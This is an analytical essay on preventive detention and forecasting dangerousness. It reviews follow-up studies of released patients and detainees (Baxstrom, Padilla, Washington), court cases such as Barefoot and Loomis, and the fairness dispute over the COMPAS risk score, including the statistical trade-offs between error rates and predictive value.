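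Recent reforms mostly help people who are already out, and don't change what the 832 must show to be released for the first time. Originally, a released IPP prisoner had to wait ten years before the Parole Board could end his licence, the period of supervision during which he can be recalled. An Act of 2024 shortened this to three years and ended some long-standing licences automatically. The Prison Reform Trust reports that 1,742 people's sentences ended in November 2024 alone. The Sentencing Act 2026 cut the wait to two years from 1 June 2026. According to the Prison Reform Trust's *Updated guide on terminating IPP and DPP licences* (2026), people whom the Board turns down can now also apply for a fresh review after a continuous year on licence.

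### Proving a negative from inside

A prisoner has almost no way to show that he would not attack anyone if released. The obvious evidence is a clean prison record, but it is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of harmless prisoners get through a year without a serious incident, and so do 90 per cent of those who would be violent outside. A clean year then multiplies the odds that a prisoner is harmless by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the odds start at even, ten clean years raise the chance that he is harmless from 50 to only about 63 per cent, even if each year counts as independent evidence. On the same assumption, a board that wanted to be 90 per cent sure would have to wait about forty years.

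Treatment ought to supply better evidence, but it can also count against the person. If a man tells his therapist about violent fantasies, the notes may reach the people who decide on his release. If he says nothing, they may conclude that he is hiding something or has made no progress. Some refuse to take part, including about 60 per cent of those held in California around 2019, and evaluators then count them as untreated. A man who was never going to reoffend has a particular difficulty, because he has no improvement to demonstrate.

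Many IPP prisoners with short minimum terms could not get a place on the programmes that the Parole Board expected them to complete. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that their detention after the minimum term was arbitrary while they waited. The court did not order the government to release everyone in that position, and completing a programme would still only have given the Board something to consider when deciding whether to release them.

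Officials have reasons to be cautious about releasing people, because new crimes can reveal a mistaken release but not a mistaken refusal. In 1965 a state hospital discharged Hendricks as "safe to be at large", words Kansas later wrote into its test for release, and soon afterwards he assaulted two more children.

Who formally carries the burden of proof matters less than lawyers often suppose. *Hendricks* describes a law that makes Kansas prove its case again every year. But if the old crimes and the old diagnosis are enough each time, the detainee has to produce new evidence to change the outcome. The IPP test puts the burden on the prisoner more openly, since a board that is unsure must refuse release. Under Slobogin's rule that longer detention needs stronger evidence, a case resting only on a twenty-year-old conviction would eventually fail. Under Walen's scheme, the person would not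 have to prove anything once the period set at sentencing had ended.

England has moved partway towards a fixed end. Under the extended sentence that replaced IPP, dangerous offenders spend longer in prison and then longer under supervision, but, as Russell Webster notes, the period on licence is finite. About one in nine prisoners is now serving an extended sentence. Some will still be dangerous when their sentence ends, but they can no longer be held or supervised under it.

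## What happened when people judged dangerous were released

Nobody can prove that a secure hospital was wrong to judge a patient dangerous if it never releases him. If a released patient attacks a stranger, the newspapers report the mistake, but if he does no harm, the staff may credit their treatment or the timing of his release. The staff also learn little about the patients they keep from the ones they release, because they release those they worry about least.

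A better test requires someone other than the forecaster to decide who is released. Courts have occasionally emptied institutions on legal grounds unrelated to any particular patient, and for some years California's commitment law allowed people to be released for procedural reasons. Researchers then followed the people who were released.

### The Baxstrom patients

New York officials kept Johnnie Baxstrom, a prisoner, in a hospital for the criminally insane after his sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that the state had denied him equal protection of the law by giving him no new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. New York then moved nearly a thousand patients in his position to ordinary mental hospitals. According to Monahan's *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, they were reputed to be among the most dangerous mental patients in the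 state. The receiving hospitals set up secure wards and gave their staff judo lessons.

*Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports that the civil hospitals released over 200 of the Baxstrom patients within a year and certified only seven as too dangerous to keep. Four years after the transfer, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), about half were still in civil hospitals, 27 per cent were living in the community and 14 per cent had died. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) reports that 26 of the 967 patients went back to a hospital for the criminally insane.

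Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, who led much of this research, found that 20 per cent of the patients assaulted someone during the four years, in hospital or outside. They also looked at 121 patients who were released into the community and spent an average of two and a half years there. Nine were convicted of a crime, one of them for a violent act.

Convictions missed some of the violence, however. Steadman and Cocozza looked at what 98 released patients had done and found that 14 had been violent. Seven of those 14 had gone back to hospital without an arrest. Age and criminal record separated the violent patients from the rest fairly well. Of the 36 patients who were under fifty and had a serious record, 11 were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Keeping all 36 in hospital would have prevented most of the violence, but it would also have confined 25 people who were not violent.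 As with the thousand defendants, predicting that no one would be violent would have produced the fewest errors.

Reviewers often treat the 80 per cent who assaulted nobody as failed predictions. That is a little unfair to the psychiatrists, because the decision to keep these patients depended on whether they were still mentally ill when their sentences expired. Many of them may never have had a careful individual forecast. The figure is good evidence against the state's general assumption that such patients were dangerous, but weaker evidence about how well a psychiatrist could predict violence if asked directly.

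### Dixon, and three studies with a comparison group

A similar group won release in Pennsylvania through *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971). Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed 438 of them for four years and found that 14 per cent had injured or tried to injure someone. The results in the two states were much the same, although the hospitals were different.

Neither study can show whether staff could tell more dangerous patients from less dangerous ones, because neither compared these patients with similar people whom the same staff had judged safe. If 14 per cent of the group judged dangerous were violent and 2 per cent of a group judged safe would have been, the predictions were informative even though most predictions of violence were wrong. Monahan reviews three studies that made such a comparison, and their results conflict.

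Cocozza and Steadman studied defendants found unfit to stand trial in New York in 1971 and 1972. Two psychiatrists had examined each defendant and judged 60 per cent of them dangerous. Over three years, police rearrested 14 per cent of those judged dangerous and 16 per cent of the others for a violent offence, so the psychiatrists' judgments apparently did not help predict who would be violent.

In a ten-year study of almost 600 offenders, Harry Kozol and his colleagues predicted violence much more accurately. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each person independently. Over five years in the community, 35 per cent of the 49 people they thought dangerous committed a serious assault, compared with 8 per cent of those they thought safe.

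The third study comes from Patuxent, the Maryland institution for the "defective delinquents" whose indefinite confinement von Hirsch criticised. Courts freed 286 patients whom the staff wanted to keep. Within three years, 46 per cent of those who went straight home had a new offence on record, violent or not, compared with 7 per cent of the patients whose release the staff had recommended. The recommended patients stayed on parole with outpatient treatment, which may explain much of the gap. Still, the Patuxent and Kozol results suggest that professionals can do better than guessing. They were wrong about most of the people they called dangerous, but those people were several times more likely to offend than the ones they called safe.

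### Barefoot v. Estelle and the Texas prisoners

In Texas, someone convicted of capital murder could be sentenced to death only if jurors decided that he would probably commit further violence and remain a continuing threat to society. The Supreme Court approved this requirement in *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), reasoning that a prediction can be difficult but still possible.

At Thomas Barefoot's sentencing for murdering a police officer, two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified, based on a hypothetical description matching his case, that such a man would be violent again. One put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association, drawing on Monahan's work, told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times in three. Monahan had expanded that work into a book in 1981, and Mossman credits it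 with a lasting influence on how courts and legal scholars see such predictions.

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court nevertheless allowed psychiatrists to testify about future dangerousness, by six votes to three. Justice White wrote that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that cross-examination and opposing experts would let jurors discount bad forecasts. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that jurors would give a doctor's opinion more weight than it deserved. White's argument depends on somebody being able to show the jury how often such experts have been wrong. That is particularly difficult in capital cases, because an execution removes any chance of checking the forecast.

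In the late 1980s, James Marquart, Sheldon Ekland-Olson and Jonathan Sorensen tracked about ninety men who had left death row in Texas after courts or the governor lifted their death sentences, and compared them with roughly a hundred capital murderers sentenced to life. Serious violence in prison was uncommon in both groups, and the men whom juries had called a continuing threat were not clearly more violent than the others.

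These men were mostly in prison, where guards limit what anyone can do, so the study does not show how they would have behaved outside prison. But the usual alternative to execution was a very long prison term, so conduct in prison was a large part of what the jurors needed to predict.

### Padilla's study in California

Sexually violent predators are committed on the assumption that they are very likely to offend again. Before Kansas passed its law, a member of the task force behind it told legislators that such people reoffend "50% to 90% of the time". In *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators*, Lave and Zimring (2018) searched the legislative record and found no study to support this claim.

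California's commitment law accidentally made it possible to test these predictions. Until 2006, California was the only state that limited each commitment to two years, after which evaluators had to find the person dangerous again and a jury had to agree. Some people were released because the evaluators or the jury did not find them dangerous. Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital, wanted to know whether the hospital's treatment worked, and planned to use people who had left without it as a comparison group. He expected 37 or 38 per cent of them to reoffend.

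Padilla had good records for 93 of 121 such people. He checked police databases and the sex-offender register, and asked local prosecutors about new arrests. The 93 spent an average of almost five years at liberty, not counting any time back in custody. In that time, six of them (6.5 per cent) were arrested for a sexual offence involving contact with a victim, and another 28 were arrested for something else. At least two state evaluators had found that each of the 93 met the legal definition, and the group's average score on the Static-99, a ten-item actuarial tool, was the same as that of the people still detained.

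A public defender heard about the study and called Padilla to testify in 2006. The state then accused him of obtaining criminal records illegally. An investigator cleared him in May 2007, but a month later the hospital's new director, Jon de Morales, ended the study. Padilla testified that the department destroyed his paper files. Lave and Zimring think officials feared for the commitment programme. In Reason's *After He Found California's Indefinite Detention of Sex Offenders Wasn't Working*, de Morales called any suggestion of a political or economic motive "bogus". The department said it could not validate the recovered data, and the files were too damaged to use when Lave and Zimring finally obtained them. Padilla died in 2013, so the result rests on his memo and sworn testimony. He usually testified for the prosecution, which makes him unlikely to have invented it.

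Because there were only six arrests, the true rate for such people could plausibly be from about 3 to 13 per cent. Padilla also lacked good records for 28 people. If a third of them had reoffended, the overall rate would rise to about 12 per cent.

Lave and Zimring contrast the 6.5 per cent with the 36 per cent predicted in the Static-99's manual for a score of six. This is somewhat unfair, because the manual dates from 2003 and its estimates were too high elsewhere, which explains some of the gap. *Field validity of the STATIC-99 and MnSOST-R among sex offenders* (2009) reports on 1,928 people screened for commitment, whose reoffending came much closer to the norms published in 2009 than to the manual's estimates.

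Later data support Padilla more strongly than his own small sample could. Azizian, Olver and colleagues (2022), in *A preliminary analysis of sexual recidivism and predictive validity of the static-99r*, studied 335 men whom California had detained or committed under the law and then released. Among the 205 followed for a full five years, 7.8 per cent were arrested or convicted for a new sexual offence. Even the revised Static-99 overpredicted reoffending, and its AUC was only 0.56 to 0.63 for the three kinds they measured.

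### Why Washington found more

States prefer to cite the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Six-Year Follow-Up of 135 Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment* (2007). Officials had referred all 135 people for commitment, but prosecutors filed no petition. Within six years, courts had convicted 23 per cent of them of a new sexual felony, and police had arrested 27 per cent for one. (Lave and Zimring give the conviction figure as 33 per cent in places, which is the share convicted of any violent felony, sexual or not.) Among all sex offenders released in Washington, the five-year conviction rate was 2.7 per cent, so the officials had evidently picked out an unusually dangerous group.

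Other states' results are closer to California's. Lave and Zimring collect several of them, and Reason adds a figure from Florida.

| Group | People | Follow-up | New sexual offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, released untreated (Padilla) | 93 | almost 5 years on average | 6.5% arrested |
| California, detained or committed, then released | 205 | 5 years | 7.8% arrested or convicted |
| Minnesota, referred but not committed | 161 | 4 years | 6.5% convicted |
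| New Jersey, recommended by two evaluators but not committed | 102 | 6.5 years on average | 10.5% convicted |
| Florida, recommended but released | 710 | up to 14 years | 10% charged |
| Washington, referred but no petition filed | 135 | 6 years | 23% convicted, 27% arrested |

Lave and Zimring attribute the Washington result to age. The people in that study were 38 on average, while those in Padilla's averaged about 50. None of the 16 people in Washington who were 50 or older was convicted of a new sexual felony, compared with 11 of the 28 who were under 30. They say the two studies are consistent once age is taken into account.

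Age probably explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two states. In Washington, 10 of the 34 people in their forties were convicted, or 29 per cent, a higher rate than among those in their thirties. If half of Padilla's group were in their forties and were convicted at the same rate, and the older half never offended, about 15 per cent of the whole group would have been convicted. Padilla found less than half that, even though he counted arrests rather than convictions. Sixteen people are also too few to establish that men over fifty are safe, since a group that size could easily have no convictions even if the true rate were 10 or 15 per cent. Some of the remaining difference between the states may come from the offences counted. Padilla left out crimes without physical contact, and leaving them out in Washington would lower its arrest figure from 27 to about 23 per cent.

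### How far the figures could be wrong

Courts and prosecutors did not choose these people at random, so those released may have been less dangerous than those detained. This matters least for the Baxstrom patients, because New York moved almost all of them, and the 20 per cent figure covers both those who stayed in hospital and those who left. But the civil hospitals decided which patients to discharge, so the 121 who reached the community were probably the safer ones. In California, the people who left resembled those who stayed in age and score, but a jury may have noticed something that the score did not measure. If those who stayed were twice as dangerous, their rate would be 13 per cent instead of 6.5. Washington's prosecutors presumably passed over the weaker cases, so the people they pursued may have been more dangerous than the 135.

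The Baxstrom patients had aged in institutions, where they had spent an average of 14 years, and a man who is harmless at 50 may have been dangerous at 36. His quiet life after release shows that the state no longer had a reason to hold him, which is what a court has to decide at each review, but it doesn't show that the original forecast was wrong. In a federal study of 9,691 released sex offenders, 3.3 per cent of those aged 45 or over were rearrested for a sex crime within three years, against 5.8 per cent in the youngest groups. Age alone might therefore halve a rate, but it would not make a high rate negligible. *Are Civilly Detained and Committed Sexually Violent Persons Released After Age 60* (2020) followed 53 people and found that 7.5 per cent, or only four people, reoffended sexually over about nine years.

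Undetected crime could change the figures most. Suppose each sexual offence has a one-in-five chance of leading to an arrest. If everyone who reoffended did so once, the 6.5 per cent arrested would imply that about 32 per cent had reoffended. If they each reoffended five times, police would arrest about two-thirds of them, and the share who reoffended would be about 10 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. But undetected crime cannot explain why the Static-99 was so far off, because it predicted that 36 per cent would be convicted, and convictions also miss undetected offences.

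A five-year study also misses people who offend later. In *Longitudinal Patterns of Sexual Recidivism by Age Over a 25-Year Follow-Up*, Brooks Holliday, Sreenivasan and colleagues traced 146 Californian sex offenders after prison and found that 34 per cent reoffended sexually within 25 years, mostly in the first 15. These were ordinary prisoners whom the state had not tried to commit. Lave and Zimring cite research in which the rate of new offences halved every five years. On that pattern, Padilla's 6.5 per cent would rise to almost 10 per cent after ten years but never pass 13.

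### The state's best reading

A lawyer for the state could combine these corrections by doubling the 6.5 per cent for later offences, doubling it again because the people still inside may be more dangerous, and then adding half again for crimes the police never hear about. That gives 39 per cent. Each correction could be right, but there is no particular reason to think they all are, and 39 per cent is still below the even chance that Slobogin would require for imprisonment.

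The state has a stronger argument if it starts with the figures from Washington. There, 39 per cent of the people under thirty were convicted of a new sexual felony within six years. That figure leaves out undetected crimes and the stronger cases, which prosecutors had already taken. Allowing for both, more than half of such people might well reoffend. The numbers are small, but the state has a serious argument that a 25-year-old man who has just left prison, and whom several evaluators consider exceptionally dangerous, is more likely than not to attack someone.

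The case for detention is much weaker for most of the people these programmes actually hold. Lave and Zimring report that residents were 52 on average in 2016. At Padilla's rate, a state would have to hold about 15 such people for five years to prevent one of them from being arrested for a sexual offence. If we apply the threshold formula for pretrial detention and leave out the harm of correct detention, holding them makes sense only if one wrongful release is more than 14 times as bad as one wrongful detention. Some jurors would apparently accept worse odds. Reason cites a survey of jurors from Texas commitment trials in which nearly 54 per cent counted a 1 per cent chance of reoffending as "likely".

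Lave and Zimring want states to prove at regular intervals that the people they confine are still dangerous, as California once had to. The follow-up studies support this even if the state is right about every disputed figure, because its interpretation is strongest for young men and is weak evidence about the same men thirty years later. When Lave and Zimring wrote in 2018, Leroy Hendricks was 83 and used a wheelchair, and they expected that he would never be able to prove himself safe.

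## Whether a sentence may depend on a risk score

The Static-99, which overpredicted reoffending in California, is a risk score calculated by adding up points for ten items. In many US states, judges see a similar score before they sentence people for ordinary crimes. The conviction already allows the judge to punish the offender, so the dispute is about how much the score may change the sentence.

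### How a score is made

The developer of a risk tool first chooses an outcome to predict from official records, such as a new arrest within two years. This choice can matter more than the statistical method. A tool built to predict any arrest may give a habitual drug user a higher risk score than a man who seldom offends but is violent when he does.

The developer then takes the records of past offenders and gives a weight to each fact that helps to predict the outcome. The usual method is logistic regression:

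log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of rearrest and each x is a fact about the person, such as 1 if he is under twenty-three and 0 if not. A computer finds the weights, b, that best fit what happened to the past offenders. Each weight shows how much a fact multiplies the odds of rearrest. The developer can round the weights to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up. The developer then divides the totals into bands such as "low" and "high", using cutoffs that the regression does not determine.

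Most tools in use are about this simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world example of advanced machine learning, a system used by Pennsylvania's parole board. The formula for COMPAS is secret, but researchers who have tried to reconstruct it think it is close to a weighted sum.

The Public Safety Assessment is a tool for decisions before trial, but its publishers disclose every point, and points scales for sentencing work in much the same way. Suppose the police arrest Daniel, who is twenty-one, for burglary while he is awaiting trial for theft. He has one earlier conviction, for shoplifting, and missed a court date last year. This is how he scores on the published scale for new criminal activity:

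| Item | Points available | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 |
| Earlier sentence of incarceration | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

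Seven points put Daniel at level 5 out of 6. If he were twenty-three, he would have five points and be at level 4. If prosecutors had dropped the theft charge before his new arrest, he would have four points and be at level 3. The scale gives more weight to an unproven charge than to any conviction, and as much weight to being young as to having been to prison. These weights may be sensible for a forecast, but they would be a strange way to measure what Daniel deserves.

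To learn what level 5 means, a court has to know what share of earlier defendants at that level were rearrested, because the level itself is not a probability. That share can differ from one county to the next.

### State v. Loomis

The leading case on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dismissed shooting charges.

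A report prepared for the judge included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending. It also contained a warning that scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to consider them at sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

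Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, partly because he could not check its accuracy. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any mistakes. This answers only part of his complaint, because he could have corrected a wrong count of his earlier arrests but had no way to find out whether the correction would have changed his score.

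Loomis also said that a score based on data about other people had denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a serious problem if the score determined the sentence, but thought that as one factor among several it gave the judge more complete information. The court acknowledged an example from Wisconsin's corrections department, in which someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent.

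Finally, Loomis complained that COMPAS took account of his sex. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis thought that being male raised his score, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. He had not claimed that using sex violated equal protection, which might have been a stronger argument. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at eighteen but made men wait until twenty-one, despite the state's statistics about young men and drinking.

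The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS risk scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the terms of supervision, and to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community. It forbade them to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. These rules are hard to apply together, because a judge who imprisons a man after concluding, partly from a score, that he cannot live safely in the community has used the score in deciding to imprison him.

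The court also required every COMPAS assessment to carry a written warning that the developer keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The warning must also note that nobody had yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's own population, and that the developer designed it for use by corrections staff, not for sentencing. The warning includes no guidance on what to do with a particular score, so a judge who reads that the tool may overrate minority offenders still doesn't know how many points to take off.

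Loomis lost because the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight" and said the sentence would have been the same without it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Applying a group's rate to one person

Psychologists and statisticians also dispute the issue behind the Wisconsin warning about groups and individuals. In *Precision of actuarial risk instruments* (2007), Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke claimed that the margin of error for one person's estimated risk is so wide that the estimate is almost meaningless.

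Hart and his colleagues started with a standard formula for the uncertainty in a measured rate. If 40 of 100 past offenders with a certain score reoffended, the formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 31 to 50 per cent for the group's true rate. The researchers then applied the same formula to a group of one, which in this example would put the individual's risk between 4 and 92 per cent.

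Douglas Mossman and the statistician Thomas Sellke replied that this misused the formula, which describes how far a rate measured in a sample may be from the true rate. In a sample of one, the measured rate can only be zero or 100 per cent, never 40. The statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid examined the original argument at length in 2015 and concluded that it should play no part in debates about risk assessment.

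Critics of the wider interval seem clearly right. A 40 per cent risk already expresses uncertainty about what one man will do, and the wider interval counts that uncertainty a second time. The argument for it would also rule out most medical prognosis. But the original interval of 31 to 50 per cent still matters, especially if the law sets a threshold within it, such as 45 per cent.

The score also leaves out facts that could change the forecast. Daniel may have stopped drinking or found a job since his last offence, and people who have done so may reoffend less often than others at level 5. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a score in about a tenth of cases for reasons like these. A judge can also adjust for such facts, although a judge's forecast, like a clinician's, still rests on comparisons with other people.

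Meyerson's objection to judging a man by his group is about fairness, so better statistics do not resolve it. Some critics would restrict risk tools to "individualised" information, such as what the person says he plans to do. Douglas and colleagues think this goes too far. Many people object to profiling only when it uses certain groups, such as those that people did not choose to join or that have suffered oppression, and a tool can leave those groups out.

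### Longer sentences for traits people did not choose

In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), the legal scholar Sonja Starr objects to sentencing people using risk scores that count sex, age, employment, education or family background. Most people would be appalled if a judge announced that a man would serve longer because he was poor. Starr argues that a score that counts poverty does the same thing, and that its scientific appearance makes the discrimination easier to accept. She considers much of this practice unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has generally refused to let the state treat individuals differently based on statistical generalisations about their sex, even accurate ones.

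Starr also argues that a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much a longer sentence would reduce it, but the scores predict only who will reoffend. A man with a high score may be just as dangerous after five years in prison as after two, while a first offender with a middling score may change a great deal.

The best argument for taking sex into account is that ignoring it would be unfair to women. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study by the American news organisation ProPublica, found that in Broward County, Florida, 47.5 per cent of women whom COMPAS rated as high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men with the same rating. A judge who read the two ratings in the same way would overestimate the women's risk. This is a good reason to correct women's scores, but a weaker reason to give a man extra years, since he is not responsible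 for what other men do.

Norval Morris and Slobogin propose limiting each sentence to a range that the offender deserves. This also helps only partly. A man would serve no more than he deserved, but he might still serve longer than an equally guilty woman because of his sex.

Douglas and colleagues suggest a more practical test, which is to compare a tool's accuracy with and without a trait such as employment. They think profiling is often objectionable because it uses a crude trait when more specific information would predict just as well. If the tool is as accurate without the trait, the developer has no excuse for including it. They warn against removing traits before making this comparison, because some evidence suggests that demographic facts improve accuracy.

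Age is the hardest case. People don't choose their age, though everyone is young at some point, and age predicts reoffending well. ProPublica found that defendants under twenty-five were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants with similar records to get a medium or high COMPAS score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less culpable. Youth therefore supports a longer sentence if the aim is to prevent crime, and a shorter one if the aim is to punish offenders as they deserve.

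### ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS

Race is not an input to these tools, but a tool can still make different mistakes about different racial groups. ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County with their later arrests. Among those who were not rearrested within two years, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score, which ProPublica counted as a prediction of reoffending. In the same group, black defendants were three times as likely to have received a high score.

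Northpointe's researchers replied that this comparison was the wrong one. A judge who sees a score does not know who will reoffend, and wants to know how often people with that score do. On that question the tool treated the two groups about equally. Both sides' figures come from the same counts:

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people not rearrested who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
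| Share of people rearrested who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who were not rearrested | 37% | 41% |
| Share of people with a low score who were rearrested | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows and Northpointe on the last two. The third row means that the positive predictive value (PPV) was 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

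These PPVs are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap ProPublica reported remains. But with the same error rates and the lower rate of reoffending, the PPV for all defendants would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent.

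### Why a tool cannot satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' demands conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. If p is a group's base rate, then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

This equation rearranges the one for PPV in the discussion of accuracy. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

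An invented example shows the conflict. Group A has 1,000 people, of whom 500 will reoffend. Group B also has 1,000, of whom 300 will. The tool finds 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and the developer can choose how to treat group B:

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, same PPV as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless people flagged | 100 | 140 | 60 |
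| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 8.6% |
| PPV | 75% | 56% | 75% |

If the error rates match, a flagged person is less likely to be dangerous in group B than in group A. Equalizing the PPVs removes that difference, but harmless people are then flagged more than twice as often in group A as in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability of reoffending. Their first condition was that scores be accurate within each group, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people given a risk of 30 per cent reoffend. The other two were that people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three conditions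 only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so a judge who estimates risks without a computer faces the same conflict.

The difference in false positives matters if judges lengthen sentences because of scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum sentence to everyone labeled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Suppose a court applied this policy to burglary, using Slobogin's suggested range of one to three years and treating medium and high COMPAS scores as high risk. At the false positive rates in ProPublica's data, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not.

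A court could narrow this gap by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants. But it would then give different sentences to two people with the same estimated risk because of their race, which would be hard to defend under the US Constitution. The theorems don't settle which kind of fairness to give up, but they show that the gap ProPublica found is not, on its own, evidence of a badly built tool. An equal PPV doesn't show that a tool is fair either, since the arrests it predicts may partly reflect where the police patrol, as in Pollanen's model.

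### Whether fairness makes predictions worse

Making a tool treat groups more equally usually makes it worse at predicting its chosen outcome. Critics of such adjustments therefore say that they lead to more crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, think that critics exaggerate this effect. They trained a standard model on the Broward data and found that it widened the racial gap already present in the data by about a fifth. They then adjusted the model so that it classified black defendants and everyone else as high risk at nearly the same rate. Its accuracy fell by about 31 per cent for black defendants and by less than 5 per cent for the others.

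But the model had become worse at predicting rearrest, whereas judges want to know whether defendants will commit more crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest black people than white people who do the same things, a tool that predicts arrests well will overstate black defendants' risk of reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that black people make up 29 per cent of those arrested for drug offences but an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. An adjustment might therefore improve a model's predictions of crime even if it worsens its predictions of arrests.

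They are right that accuracy at predicting arrests is a poor measure of what the public would lose. But they also argue that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased should expect the adjusted version to be at least as accurate at predicting real offending. That doesn't follow, because an adjustment can go too far. If biased policing accounts for a third of the gap in arrests, a model that removes the whole gap will be wrong in the other direction.

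The evidence from drug offences is fairly strong because surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. For violence, which matters more to a judge choosing between prison and probation, the cited research controls for poverty and neighbourhood. Such research can show that race does not itself make people violent, but not that two groups have the same base rate if one is much more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods.

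The adjusted model's mistakes also suggest a real drawback. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai label the errors inconsistently, but their discussion implies that the number of black defendants wrongly rated as high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number wrongly rated as low risk rose from 107 to 250. The model apparently became fairer mainly by rating very few people as high risk. Some of the additional 143 people may have been arrested for things that white defendants get away with, but probably not all of them were.

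### What judges do with the scores

Much of this argument assumes that scores change sentences. The best evidence comes from Virginia, which introduced a risk score in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). At first, judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But Stevenson and Doleac could not detect any fall in overall imprisonment or reoffending, and judges relied on the scores less over time.

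Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges departed from the score's recommendations in consistent ways, being more lenient towards some defendants because of age, marital status or employment, and harsher towards black defendants. Leniency towards the young removed much of the score's potential benefit, because young people are among the most likely to reoffend. This leniency was not necessarily a mistake, since a judge may think that a nineteen-year-old deserves less punishment even if he is more dangerous. The harsher treatment of black defendants has no such defence, and removing bias from the score would not have prevented it.

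Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Far fewer people would have gone to prison and reoffending would have risen slightly, but young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older ones. Slobogin, who wants scores to reduce imprisonment, regrets how often judges ignore them. He cites a 2016 study in which Virginia's judges overrode 40 per cent of the recommendations. They imprisoned 42 per cent of the people recommended for alternatives to prison and did not imprison 23 per cent of those recommended for prison.

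Risk assessment also disappointed in Kentucky, which made it mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study by Stevenson, which found that missed court dates and pretrial crime then increased. Rural judges responded more than urban ones, so a law meant to make decisions more consistent had quite different effects in different places.

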